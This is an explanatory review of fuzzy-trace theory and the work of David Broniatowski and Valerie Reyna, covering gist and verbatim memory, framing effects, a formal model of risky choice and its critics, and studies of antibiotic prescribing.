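# David Broniatowski and Valerie Reyna on gist, risk decisions and the explanation of AI output

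## Fuzzy-trace theory and Broniatowski's work with Reyna

Fuzzy-trace theory is a psychological account of how people remember, reason and decide. According to the theory, people store information in two forms at once: a verbatim representation, which is a memory of the exact words or numbers, and a gist representation, which is a simple, qualitative memory of what the information means to them. A patient who hears that a treatment carries a 0.1% chance of serious harm may remember the figure, and will also form an impression such as "essentially no risk". The impression usually influences the patient's decision more than the figure does.

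The psychologist Valerie Reyna developed fuzzy-trace theory with Charles Brainerd, who studies memory and higher reasoning in children and adults (National Academy of Education, *Charles Brainerd*). Reyna trained in experimental psychology and is now a professor of human development at Cornell University (Decision-Making and Systems Architecture Laboratory, *Valerie F. Reyna*). David Broniatowski came to the theory from engineering. He is a professor of engineering management and systems engineering at George Washington University and deputy director of TRAILS, a research institute where he leads work on how people come to trust AI systems. His fields range from decisions under risk to behavioral epidemiology (TRAILS, *David Broniatowski, Co-PI*). Reyna is also part of the TRAILS leadership.

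Broniatowski and Reyna have worked together since at least 2014, when they presented *A Mathematical Formalization of Fuzzy Trace Theory* to the Cognitive Science Society. Their model was the first to represent gist, and the different levels of precision a gist can have, mathematically. The 2014 version predicted which option most people would pick, and a logistic version in 2015 predicted how strong the preference would be. They added differences between individuals in 2016, and *A formal model of fuzzy-trace theory* (2018) set out the full lattice model. Also in 2018, they and several colleagues published a study of how patients and clinicians think about antibiotics for respiratory infections.

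Broniatowski then applied the theory to technical communication, writing about intelligence analysis in 2019 and surveying NASA employees about space debris in 2020. He began working on AI around the same time. Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) described user experiments on how people's skills and personality traits affect how they interpret machine-learning output, and in 2021 Broniatowski wrote a report for NIST, the US standards agency, that distinguishes interpretability from explainability. Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024) reported an experiment with users of an automated system in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*. Reyna rejoined him for the most recent project. In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues (2025) described a study of doctors and medical students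 who receive a model's advice on antibiotics, which they had not yet piloted.

### Two memories of the same message

Psycholinguists distinguished wording from meaning in the 1970s, before fuzzy-trace theory, but they assumed that people first take in the wording, extract the meaning from it and then let the wording fade. The theory breaks with that assumption. Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, identifies as its central tenet that people encode, store, retrieve and forget memories of wording and of meaning separately and roughly in parallel.

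Experiments by Reyna and Kiernan in the mid-1990s tested whether people derive meaning from wording. Suppose someone reads that the bird is in the cage and that the cage is under the table, and later sees the test sentence "The bird is under the table", which follows from the originals but never appeared. If people derived meaning from wording, those who recognized the original sentences should also have been more likely to "recognize" the inference. Shortly after reading, recognizing the originals was unrelated to "recognizing" the inference. A week later the relation was positive, because by then people were accepting both kinds of sentence based on gist. When the experimenters repeated the sentences and tested people sooner, the relation turned negative, because readers who remembered the wording clearly used it to reject the inference.

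Gist and verbatim memory can also exist without each other. When a word such as "doctor" flashes by too quickly for people to register it, they still respond faster to "nurse", so they must have picked up some of the meaning without the wording. Nonsense syllables leave only a verbatim trace, which fades fast. Reyna's article is a proponent's review and draws heavily on work from Reyna's own circle, but the evidence that the two kinds of memory are independent comes from a somewhat wider group. Brainerd and Reyna reviewed more than a dozen experiments by different investigators and found no dependence of gist on verbatim memory.

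### Some, more, and how much

Gist varies in precision, and Broniatowski and Reyna (2016) use three levels of representation in *Process Modeling of Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*. The categorical level distinguishes some of a quantity from none, and the ordinal level distinguishes more from less. At the interval level, people use the exact quantities and can calculate an expected value by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results.

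In a made-up medical case, a doctor tells a patient that the chance of a heart attack over the next ten years is 20%, and that a drug would lower it to 15%. At the interval level, the drug prevents five heart attacks among every hundred such patients. At the ordinal level, the risk is lower with the drug. At the categorical level, taking the drug and not taking it are the same, since both leave some risk.

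In Reyna's account, people start with the categorical level and move to a more precise one only if they cannot tell the options apart. Here both options carry "some risk", so the patient makes an ordinal comparison between "less risk" and "more risk", which favors the drug, and can stop there. If a treatment removed the danger entirely, comparing "some risk" with "no risk" would be enough. If the drug also had unpleasant side effects, it would mean less risk of one thing and more of another, so the ordinal comparison would not decide between the options and the patient would need the numbers.

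The gist of a number depends on what the number measures and on what the person knows, so finding it takes more than rounding. Reyna points out that a 20% chance of rain is low while a 20% chance of a heart attack is high, and that people can treat a quantity above zero as nil. Patients who have just been diagnosed with a rare condition often have no gist to rely on, so they fall back on the literal figures.

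### The disease problem

Most of the argument over the theory's account of risk runs through one problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised. (Reyna later did postdoctoral work with Tversky.) People imagine that the United States is preparing for an unusual disease and that, if nobody acts, 600 people will die. They choose between two programs. Some people read the choice in terms of lives saved, others in terms of deaths. Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, gives both versions:

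| Wording | Sure option | Risky option | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 that none will | Sure |
| Loss | 400 people will die | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 will | Risky |

If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so the two sure options are the same program. The two risky options are also the same program, and they save 200 people on average. A consistent decision maker would therefore make the same choice in both versions, but most people avoid the risk when they read about lives saved and take it when they read about deaths. This shift is the framing effect, and DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, counts it among the best-established findings in psychology.

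Tversky and Kahneman explained it with prospect theory. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the wording moves that point. People who read "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count the lives gained, while people who read "die" tend to start from everyone alive and count the lives lost. Each additional life gained or lost makes less difference to them than the one before.

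A square root can illustrate such a value curve. Saving 200 people for sure is worth about 14.1. Saving 600 is worth about 24.5, but a one-third chance of it is worth only 8.2, so the sure option is better. For losses, 400 certain deaths are worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth about −16.3, so the gamble looks less bad. In prospect theory, people also give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they deserve, which makes a risky gain less attractive and a risky loss less frightening. The actual curves differ from a square root, and people respond more strongly to losses than to gains, but the reversal comes from the bend in the curve.

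Reyna's explanation uses hardly any arithmetic. In the gain version, the gist of the sure option is "some people are saved" and the gist of the gamble is "some people are saved or none are". The first part of the gamble matches the sure option, so the remaining contrast is between saving some and saving none. In the loss version, the sure option means that some people die and the gamble means that some die or none do, so the contrast is between some deaths and none.

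To get from these categories to a choice, a person also has to apply a value, such as the principle that saving some people is better than saving none, or that no deaths are better than some. Broniatowski and Reyna call the positive or negative value attached to a category its valence. Someone who saw the same contrast but did not care about human life would have no reason to prefer either program.

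Both explanations fit the standard result, so researchers have to alter the problems to test between them. Reyna and Brainerd replaced the numbers with vague phrases for the outcomes, the probabilities or both. With both replaced, a choice might be between saving some people and some probability of saving either some or none. If people's perception of the numbers produced the framing effect, removing the numbers should have weakened it. The effect survived in every version and was largest when all the numbers were gone. Reyna grants that prospect theory could account for a gain–loss difference without numbers through reference points and a dislike of loss, but a larger effect is harder for the theory to explain.

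The numbers still matter in fuzzy-trace theory. People's preference for the sure option weakens when the gamble could save 630 people instead of 600, which makes it slightly better on average. The framing effect also disappears when people learn that their choice will be repeated many times. Reyna thinks repetition removes the prospect of saving nobody, and therefore the contrast between saving some people and saving none.

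As DeKay notes, the sure option in the gain version describes what happens to 200 people but leaves out the other 400, and several rival explanations start from that omission.

### Intuition as the advanced form of thinking

Prospect theory does little to explain how the bias develops as a person grows up, but dual-process theories do address this. They usually divide the mind into an old, fast, intuitive system and a newer, slower, analytical one. On this account, biases come chiefly from the intuitive system, and good reasoning depends on the analytical system correcting it. Biases should therefore shrink as children grow up and get better at calculating and at controlling their impulses.

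Fuzzy-trace theory also has two modes of thought, but Reyna considers intuition the more advanced one. Analysis works on verbatim details and can be mindless, as when someone multiplies the figures in a problem without asking whether the product means anything. Intuition works on gist, and getting the gist right takes knowledge and experience. Intuition is fast and mostly unconscious, as in the older accounts, but it develops late. Reyna distinguishes it from impulsiveness, which declines with age while reliance on gist grows. An adult offered a million dollars to play Russian roulette refuses at once, whereas Reyna argues that an adolescent may start weighing the money against the odds.

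The ranking leads to the counterintuitive prediction that some errors should become more common as people mature. Reyna takes one example from a 1999 study by Markovits and Dumas. When asked whether two people who have a friend in common must be friends with each other, young children correctly say no. Older children, who know more about how friendships work, are more likely to say yes.

Reyna and Ellis tested the prediction on risky choice in 1994, in *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects in Children's Risky Decision Making*, with preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders. According to UBC Sauder's *Reyna & Ellis Risk Task*, each child chose between a sure option and a gamble, with real prizes, in nine gain problems and nine loss problems. The sure option was a transparent bag of prizes. The gamble was a wooden spinner with colored areas for the probabilities and a bag of prizes on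 each area. Children began the gain problems with nothing. They began the loss problems with a stock of prizes and chose how to risk losing some of it. The odds varied, and the options were worth 1, 4 or 30 prizes on average.

The younger children attended to differences in quantity and showed no framing effect, while the older ones treated different amounts as roughly the same thing, "some prizes", and did show it. Reyna's later account adds a stage in between, starting around second grade, in which many children show the effect in reverse. They gamble for gains, where the gamble offers the bigger prize, and take the sure loss, which is smaller than the loss they would risk by gambling. The adult pattern first emerges for small stakes (one prize for sure against a chance of two), while the reverse pattern persists for large ones (30 against 60). This is to be expected if children are only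 beginning to lump amounts together, since 1 and 2 are easier to lump than 30 and 60.

Levin, Bossard and colleagues (2014), in *The combined role of task, child's age and individual differences in understanding decision processes*, call the literature on age and framing mixed. They cite a 2005 experiment in which Schlottmann and Tring, who presented gains and losses differently, found framing effects in children as young as five. They also cite work by Toplak, West and Stanovich in which performance on a set of reasoning tasks, including resistance to framing, improved with age, much as a dual-process theorist would expect. Reyna and Ellis's finding probably depends in part on their props, which kept the prizes visible so that young children didn't have to subtract. It shows that framing effects can be absent in young children who understand the options. This casts doubt on the idea that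 the bias is primitive, but it doesn't establish a single course of development.

The evidence from adults is consistent with the 1994 study. Reyna reports that experienced intelligence officers showed a larger framing effect than college students did. In hospital studies, cardiologists distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients better than generalists did, and the more expert physicians used simpler representations to do it. Yet about a third of the physicians' probability judgments contradicted one another. "Advanced" here means associated with better real-world outcomes, which a person can achieve without being logically consistent.

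### Numeracy and need for cognition

People differ in how much they rely on gist, and two traits recur in Broniatowski and Reyna's studies. One is numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers and probabilities. Researchers measure it with short tests, and a typical question is what percentage equals 20 chances in 100. More numerate people take the numbers in a risky choice closer to face value, which suggests that they rely more on the interval level and less on the categorical one. But they may still misunderstand the problem. Reyna describes highly numerate people who automatically compute ratios and apply them where they make no sense.

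Need for cognition is a person's tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Broniatowski and Reyna give it a different role from numeracy, and the two are uncorrelated in the studies they cite. Someone high in need for cognition who sees both versions of the disease problem is more likely to notice that they are the same problem and give the same answer to both. Someone who sees only one version can't make this comparison, so the size of a framing effect depends partly on whether the experimenter shows each person one wording or both.

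## The formal model of risky choice and its experimental tests

Fuzzy-trace theory explains in words why people avoid the gamble in one version of the disease problem and take it in the other, but predicting how many people will choose the gamble takes a mathematical model. Broniatowski and Reyna (2015) built one in *Formalizing Risky Choice with a Logistic Model of Fuzzy Trace Theory*. Their model represents each option at the categorical, ordinal and interval levels, gives each level one vote, and turns the votes into the probability that a person chooses the gamble.

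### How the levels vote

A vote of −1 favors the sure option, +1 favors the gamble, and 0 means that the options are tied at that level. Broniatowski and Reyna's example is a choice between a sure $180 and a gamble with a 0.9 chance of $250 and a 0.1 chance of nothing.

At the categorical level, the sure option is "some money" and the gamble is "some money or no money". Most people value some money over none, so the vote is −1. At the ordinal level, an option wins only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The gamble offers more money but a lower chance of getting it, so the vote is 0. At the interval level, the gamble is worth $225 on average (0.9 × $250), more than the sure $180, so the vote is +1.

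In their 2016 paper, Broniatowski and Reyna define the categories geometrically. They treat each possible outcome as a point on a plane, with the amount of money on one axis and its probability on the other. A 0.1 chance of no money lies on the line where the amount is zero. That line is also the edge of the region for "some money", so the point belongs to both categories. The model assumes that people pick the category with the fewest dimensions, so they read the outcome as "no money", because a line has fewer dimensions than a plane. After interpreting an outcome this way, people use their values to judge whether they want it.

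### From votes to probabilities

People who face the same choice don't all answer alike, so the versions from 2015 on use a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·x + b))

Here x is the list of three votes and a is a list of three weights. The term a·x is the sum of the votes, each multiplied by its weight. The term b is the group's general taste for risk. When a·x + b is zero, half the people gamble.

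If all the weights are 1 in the $180 example, the votes cancel (−1 + 0 + 1 = 0) and the choice depends on b alone. With b at 0.25, a slight taste for risk, the model predicts that 56% will gamble. A more numerate group would give the interval vote more weight. If that weight rose to 1.5 and the categorical weight fell to 0.5, the prediction would be 78%.

In the 2015 paper, Broniatowski and Reyna fitted the model to 26 studies of the disease problem from several countries. The risk term, b, tended to be lower in countries whose people score as less comfortable with uncertainty (a correlation of −0.455). This suggests that b reflects a real characteristic of the participants, although a comparison of whole countries can't identify which one.

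In most of their tests, Broniatowski and Reyna use a single number for all three weights. This keeps the model simple, but a small fitted weight could then have more than one cause. Participants might have relied on the exact numbers, or they might have noticed that two problems were the same.

### Taking the disease problem apart

In the gain version of the disease problem, the categorical vote is −1, because the sure option saves some people and the gamble may save none. The ordinal vote is 0, because the gamble could save more people but with a lower probability. The interval vote is also 0, because both options save 200 people on average.

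Truncated problems, which leave out part of the gamble's description, change these votes. Suppose the gamble reads only "a 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved". Both options now mean that some people are saved, and every vote is 0. If the gamble instead reads only "a 2/3 probability that no people will be saved", the contrast between some and none is starker. The ordinal vote now favors the sure option too, since it saves more people with more probability. In the loss version the signs are reversed. With a weight of 0.6 and no general taste for risk, the formula gives these probabilities:

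| Gamble's description | Votes in the gain version | Choose the gamble, gain version | Choose the gamble, loss version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −1, 0, 0 | 35% | 65% |
| Zero outcome omitted | 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Nonzero outcome omitted | −1, −1, 0 | 23% | 77% |

Reyna and Brainerd first used such problems in 1991 to test prospect theory. In that theory, a zero outcome adds nothing to a gamble's value, so leaving it out shouldn't change anyone's choice. But when they left it out, the framing effect disappeared. Reyna (2023), in *Models of Risky Choice Across Ages, Frames, and Individuals*, argues that this result rules out prospect theory's curved responses to outcomes and probabilities as the cause of framing, but she keeps the theory's idea of a reference point.

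The results for the other truncation also matched the model. In the studies that Broniatowski and Reyna analyzed, the average fitted strength of the framing effect was 0.6 for standard problems and 1.2 when the nonzero outcome was missing. Under the model, the strength should exactly double because two equally weighted votes replace one.

One of the votes behind that result is questionable, however. Taken literally, a 2/3 probability of saving nobody has an expected value of zero, so the interval vote should also go to the sure option, giving it three votes. The model gives it only two, which requires people to fill in the missing 600 for themselves. Broniatowski and Reyna respond to worries about missing information by saying that the truncation effects stay the same when people have all the information and the experimenter only directs their attention to one part.

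### When one person sees both versions

Framing effects are weaker when the same person answers both the gain and the loss version. The average strength in such studies was 0.47, significantly lower than in the 26 studies that gave each person one version.

In 2016, Broniatowski and Reyna tried to explain this at the level of individuals. In their account, people who aren't numerate follow the problem's wording, while numerate people choose according to their taste for risk. They also proposed that when the second version of the problem appears, people high in need for cognition repeat their earlier answer, and the others treat the problem as new.

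They compared this account with three published experiments, estimating the share of each kind of person from other studies. For 292 people tested by Stanovich and West, they predicted that 205 would answer consistently, 69 would show the usual framing effect and 18 would show the reverse. The actual numbers were 202, 73 and 17. Their predictions for the other two experiments were less close, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

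This is a good match, but it is less certain that the trait involved is numeracy. The estimate that 59% of people were numerate came from the size of the framing effect in earlier studies, not from a test of numeracy. Another trait that makes people ignore the wording would give the same numbers.

### The Allais paradox and the lattice model

*A formal model of fuzzy-trace theory* (2018) combined the earlier pieces and extended them to more problems. It arranges the gists in a lattice, a mathematical hierarchy in which some pairs of items have a rank order and others don't. The values people apply to these gists come from social and moral principles in long-term memory. One of the model's main tests is the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The paradox involves no gain or loss wording.

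In the first of Allais's two problems, people choose between $1 million for sure and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise in either case. Many people choose the sure million in the first problem and the chance of $5 million in the second.

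The second problem differs from the first only in replacing an 89% chance of $1 million, which both options contained, with an 89% chance of nothing. According to expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice, changing both options in the same way should not affect which one a person prefers.

Reyna explains the switch by how people categorize the options. In the first problem, the sure option means some money and the gamble means some money or none. In the second, both options mean some money or none, so people rely on more precise comparisons, which favor the $5 million.

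Under the 2015 voting rules, the votes are −1, 0 and +1 in the first problem and 0, 0 and +1 in the second. With equal weights of 0.6 and no general preference for or against risk, the model predicts that the share choosing the riskier option rises from 50% to 65%, which is a shift in the right direction. But to predict that most people take the sure million in the first problem, the model must also include a categorical weight larger than the interval weight, or a general dislike of risk.

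### Fitting old results and predicting new ones

A single framing experiment can't test the model's numerical predictions. It yields two percentages, one for each version, and the model has two adjustable quantities, the common weight and the risk term, so it can match any result. In Tversky and Kahneman's original study, 72% chose the sure program in the gain version and 78% chose the gamble in the loss version. A weight of about 1.1 and a risk term of about 0.16 reproduce both figures. The model can be shown to be wrong only when the same values have to fit several studies.

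In 2016, Broniatowski and Reyna compared several ways of setting those values across 88 pairs of gain and loss problems. They scored each with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes adjustable quantities. Lower scores are better. A model in which everyone chooses at random scored 14,982. Using average values for all the studies scored 13,676, and using separate values for groups of similar studies gave the best score, 13,409. Fitting every study separately scored slightly worse, at 13,491, because of the penalty for the extra adjustable quantities. Most of the improvement over random choice therefore came from the votes and a single set of averages.

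Broniatowski and Reyna also estimated the values for each study from the other studies in its group, which is a more demanding test than fitting every result after the fact. The 2018 paper reports that the model predicted 82 of 88 pairs, covering 16 variations on the problems, and 153 of 170 conditions taken one at a time. However, the studies' results had already been published when they wrote the rules and chose the groups. The paper also reports new experiments, with similar results for individuals.

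Mar and Liu (2022), in *From Cognitive to Computational Modeling*, give another reason for caution about the 82, objecting that someone has to decide by hand which gists and values apply to each problem. They built a version that works from the text, using a language-processing program trained on 22,601 news articles to assign each option to a category and classify that category as positive or negative. The program also calculates expected values. If the categories and the expected values favor the same option, the model chooses it. Otherwise, a risk parameter determines the choice.

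Their model also predicted 82 of the 88 pairs. Yet in their own worked example, the computer program puts both options in the gain version into the same category, "life", with the same positive score, so it misses the contrast between some and none that the original explanation depends on. If a model without that contrast does equally well, the prediction rate is weak evidence for the contrast.

The scoring was also lenient. Mar and Liu counted a pair as predicted when the forecast didn't differ significantly from the result, a standard that is easier to meet when a study is small. They list among the 2018 model's failures a truncated problem about diseased fish, in which the two versions produced different choices even though the zero outcome was missing.

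Individual choices were harder to predict. For 121 students answering 38 problems, Mar and Liu's best version was right 63% of the time. BERT, a general language model with no theory of choice built in, reached 62%.

In discussing a comparison of formal models by Huizenga and colleagues (2023), Reyna argues that a theory deserves more credit for predicting the direction of an effect and explaining why it occurs than for describing it afterwards. The truncation effects meet that standard. Huizenga and colleagues found that categorical gist together with the probability of a gain explained most people's choices. The role of probability is a problem for the voting model, because its categorical vote is the same whether a gamble has a 10% or a 90% chance of paying.

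### What happens when both options are complete

The most serious challenge comes from experiments that fill in what the standard disease problem leaves out, such as the fate of the other 400 people in the gain version. Dou and DeKay (2019), in *Is the Risky-Choice Framing Effect an Artifact of Mismatched Options?*, pointed out that each of the two options can be described by its good side, its bad side or both. This gives nine combinations in each version and 81 ways to compare a gain version with a loss version. The 2018 review had results for seven of these comparisons.

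In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) tested all 81 variants with 906 people online and 521 students. The information included in the descriptions explained much of the variation in choices, but a considerable framing effect remained. The effect appeared even when both options were fully described, although that finding was based on only 97 people and the sure option always came first.

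DeKay therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 US adults, who resembled the national population on most measures but had more education. Each person answered four problems in the same wording, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and the order of the options varied at random. These are the shares who chose the gamble:

| Descriptions | Gain version | Loss version | Difference in points |
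|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 |
| Zero outcome omitted | 36.7% | 29.6% | −7.1 |
| Nonzero outcome omitted | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 |
| Both options complete | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 |

The truncated problems came out roughly as fuzzy-trace theory predicts. The usual effect vanished when the problem omitted the zero outcome and grew much stronger when it omitted the nonzero outcome. This increase was larger than the 2015 model predicts. On the model's scale, these percentages make the effect about 3.4 times as strong as the standard one, but two votes should only double it. Three votes, which the literal reading of the gamble gives, would come closer.

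The last row is the main difficulty for the model, which predicts no difference between the versions when both options are complete. People were in fact more willing to gamble in the loss version. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four scenarios and regardless of which option came first. Earlier studies had not found this effect, but they typically had fewer than 100 people in this condition, and most took place outside the United States. DeKay suggests that they may have missed the effect by chance, though differences in participants or procedures could also matter.

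### "Some not saved" and "none saved"

A complete description of the sure option adds that 400 people will not be saved. The model's prediction for complete options then depends partly on how "some people are not saved" ranks against the gamble's "no people are saved", a comparison that the 2018 paper left unclear.

According to DeKay, the 2018 paper treats "none saved" as part of the category "some saved", much as the zero line belongs to the edge of the region for "some money". It also ranks "some saved" above "some not saved". Together these rules imply that "none saved" is better than "some not saved", which would make losing all 600 people preferable to losing 400. DeKay tested this reading and two others, one that ranks the two phrases equally and one that ranks "some not saved" higher. The last fitted the choices best, but none of the three predicts a framing effect with complete options,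 because the additional comparisons cancel out.

In 2015, Tombu and Mandel proposed the explicated valence account, in which choices depend on whether the description of each option mentions good outcomes, bad outcomes or both. In the standard gain version, the sure option sounds purely good and the gamble sounds mixed, so people take the sure option. In the loss version, the sure option sounds purely bad, so the mixed gamble is more attractive. The original account has the same problem as fuzzy-trace theory. When both options are described completely, both are mixed, so the wording should make no difference.

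DeKay revised the account by treating "400 people will not be saved" as less bad than "no people will be saved". On a scale where "200 people will be saved" is worth +1 and "no people will be saved" is worth −1, "400 people will not be saved" is worth only −0.23. The complete sure option then sounds mildly good in the gain version and mildly bad in the loss version, which produces a smaller framing effect of about the right size. DeKay did not specify the revision in advance and estimated the value from the same data. But with that value kept fixed, the revised account also outperformed the earlier versions of both theories on the 2024 data, so its fit is not limited to one experiment.

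Another explanation for the framing effect is that the standard wording is ambiguous. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the sure option better than the gamble, and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which makes the sure option worse. Their choices would then be sensible given how they read the options. Mandel found that many people do read the sure options this way. But complete descriptions remove the ambiguity, and an effect of 9.9 points remained with them, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

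DeKay doesn't reject fuzzy-trace theory's main idea. All the versions that DeKay tested explained the effects of complete and incomplete descriptions reasonably well, which prospect theory doesn't do. Most of these versions rely on categorical representations, which DeKay credits fuzzy-trace theory with introducing. DeKay proposes making the categories less absolute, so that a description can be more or less positive.

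Broniatowski and Reyna do not appear to have replied to DeKay directly. In a 2025 article on plea bargaining, Reyna extended the theory to cover ambiguous options and the positive and negative valence of outcomes. DeKay cites this extension when discussing the ranking of "some not saved" above "none saved". That ranking improved the theory's fit but did not explain the effect with complete options.

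## Antibiotics, vaccines and online health messages

Broniatowski and Reyna have also looked for categorical reasoning in how patients and doctors decide whether to use antibiotics for a cough, a cold or a sore throat. Viruses cause most of these infections, and antibiotics do nothing against viruses. Unnecessary prescriptions expose patients to side effects and help resistant bacteria spread.

### Two reasons for wanting an antibiotic

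The usual explanation for patients' demand for antibiotics is that they confuse viruses with bacteria. Broniatowski and Reyna's phrase for this is "germs are germs." Public health campaigns such as Get Smart, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, therefore taught the difference. If confusion were the main cause, these lessons should reduce demand.

Fuzzy-trace theory suggests another explanation, the "why not take a risk?" gist. A sick patient who goes without antibiotics stays sick, while one who takes them may stay sick or may get better. As in the loss version of the disease problem, the gamble is the only way to avoid a bad outcome. A patient who reasons this way assumes that the drug might help and does essentially no harm. Even patients who know the difference between viruses and bacteria can reason this way, because they may not know which is causing the cough.

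In *Germs Are Germs, and Why Not Take a Risk?*, Broniatowski, Klein and Reyna (2015) compared the two explanations by surveying 113 patients at an urban emergency department. Between January and April 2013, the patients filled in a paper form after seeing a doctor and before going home, rating 17 statements on a five-point scale. One of the "why not take a risk?" statements was that the drug might not work but "it's better to be safe than sorry".

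Eighty-six patients (76%) agreed with at least one "why not take a risk?" statement, and 54 (48%) agreed with at least one "germs are germs" statement. The two views were only weakly correlated (r = 0.16). According to Broniatowski's talk on the survey, more educated patients were less likely to think that antibiotics work against viruses, but education was unrelated to the "why not take a risk?" gist.

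The weak correlation is better evidence for two separate motives than the gap between 76% and 48%. Agreeing with a single statement was enough to count as endorsing a view, and many people will agree that it is better to be safe than sorry. Some patients also counted as both endorsing and rejecting "germs are germs". 54 endorsed it and 81 rejected it, which is more than the total of 113, so some must have agreed with one statement and disagreed with another. Of the 81 who rejected it, 61 still endorsed "why not take a risk?".

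The answers about side effects are harder to reconcile with the theory. Seventy-five patients agreed that antibiotics might have harmful side effects, yet 52 of them also endorsed "why not take a risk?", a view that supposedly depends on believing the drug is harmless. They may have known about side effects and still thought the risk was practically nil, or they may have agreed with the statement about side effects as a general appeal to caution.

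Only 19% of the patients had flu-like symptoms, while 62% came in with injuries. Broniatowski found no difference between these groups, but the roughly 20 people with flu-like symptoms were too few to rule one out. Another survey, *A mixed methods study to understand patient expectations for antibiotics*, supports the point that knowledge isn't enough. Its respondents knew a good deal about antibiotics, but 19.5% still expected a prescription for a cold or flu. In focus groups, people said antibiotics helped them feel better and might stop the illness from getting worse.

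Doctors prescribe more antibiotics when they think patients want them, and they often misjudge what patients want. In the surveys reported in *Antibiotics Usage and Avoidance in Germany and Poland*, 22% of Polish patients tended to demand antibiotics, while physicians estimated the share at 37%. In Germany, the figures were 31% and 38%.

### What clinicians believe and what they prescribe

Doctors know that antibiotics don't work against viruses, so "germs are germs" can't explain much of their prescribing. *Categorical Risk Perception Drives Variability in Antibiotic Prescribing in the Emergency Department* (Klein, Martinez and colleagues, including Broniatowski and Reyna, 2017) tested whether the "why not take a risk?" gist could explain doctors' prescribing. The team surveyed physicians, residents and physician assistants at two emergency departments in Maryland and compared their answers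 with their prescribing records.

The clinicians first read about a patient whose symptoms pointed to a viral infection, for which guidelines advise against antibiotics. They then rated 23 pairs of statements, with one statement in each pair reversing the other so that a habit of agreeing would not distort the results. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people rate alike, produced two scores. One matched "why not take a risk?" and the other the view that antibiotics may be harmful.

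The records covered 4,474 visits by adults with respiratory infections or pneumonia to the 69 clinicians in the analysis. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 64.2% of the visits, but individual rates ranged from 7% to 91%. Half of the patients whose diagnosis never calls for an antibiotic received one.

Klein and colleagues report the link between beliefs and prescribing as odds ratios. The odds of a prescription are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one. An odds ratio of 1.28 means that the odds are 28% higher for each one-point rise in the score, and a ratio of 1 means no association. The analysis adjusted for diagnosis, age, fever and other features of the visit. Asterisks mark statistically significant results:

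| Visits | "Why not take a risk?" | "Antibiotics may be harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| All (4,474) | 1.28* | 0.81* |
| Antibiotics always indicated (762) | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| Antibiotics sometimes indicated (1,274) | 1.28 | 0.52* |
| Antibiotics never indicated (2,438) | 1.32* | 0.94 |

The "why not take a risk?" column fits the theory well. That gist made no difference when patients clearly needed antibiotics, and it was associated with more prescribing when they clearly did not. The column for concern about harm fits less well. Such concern was associated with much less prescribing in uncertain cases, but it had no significant association with prescribing in cases where antibiotics were never indicated, the main target of campaigns against overuse.

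Jeffrey Linder, a physician who studies antibiotic prescribing, questioned the size of the effect. In *Capsule Commentary on Klein et al., Categorical Risk Perception Drives Variability* (2017), he pointed out that 28% higher odds might raise prescribing only from 64% to 69%. Clinicians two points apart on the score would differ more, with rates of about 64% and 74%, but that gap is still a small part of a range from 7% to 91%.

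Linder also objected that the study mixed diagnoses. Its largest category put the common cold together with sinusitis and tonsillitis, though these differ in whether they need antibiotics. The separate analyses by need for antibiotics partly address this objection. Linder added that the same clinician may, and probably should, think differently about a cold and about pneumonia. Klein and colleagues measured each clinician's beliefs once, after a description of a single patient, so their analyses don't address this point.

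The visits took place before the survey, so answering the questions can't have influenced the prescriptions. But a long habit of prescribing freely could have led clinicians to regard the drugs as harmless.

In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Antibiotic Prescribing for Upper Respiratory Infections* (2018), Broniatowski, Klein and colleagues put similar questions to 149 clinicians and 225 patients at two urban emergency departments, and to 519 people online. Clinicians knew more about antibiotics than patients did and worried more about side effects, yet "why not take a risk?" was the predominant gist in both groups. Among the online respondents, this gist also predicted whether they expected antibiotics and whether they had received them before. The researchers describe the reasoning as rational for the individual, though it can harm that person through side effects and everyone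 else through resistance.

### "Will not help, can hurt"

Based on these studies, Broniatowski recommends that clinicians who have decided against antibiotics tell patients that the drug will not help and can hurt. The choice is then between staying sick and staying sick with possible side effects. The message should be categorical because patients can easily dismiss a small percentage.

Under the theory, the message has to say both that the drug won't help and that it can cause harm. Patients who hear only about harm may still see a chance of getting better. Most patients who acknowledged side effects still endorsed "why not take a risk?", which suggests that many would. Patients who hear only that the drug won't help have little reason to want it but no reason to refuse it. Clinicians can honestly give the full message only when they are confident of the diagnosis. Those who prescribe because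 the infection might be bacterial can't say that the drug won't help.

For clinicians, Klein and colleagues suggest combining this kind of education with regular prompts to consider side effects. None of the three studies can show that either approach would work. The two patient surveys measured attitudes, and the prescribing study compared clinicians who already differed in their beliefs. Those clinicians may also have differed in training, time pressure or general caution, in which case changing their beliefs alone might not change their prescribing.

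A trial could test the "will not help, can hurt" message by assigning some clinicians to use it and others to carry on as before, but nobody appears to have published one. Linder called for experiments of this kind in 2017, under the name "gist shift", and had already helped run a randomized trial of other behavioral ways to reduce antibiotic prescriptions.

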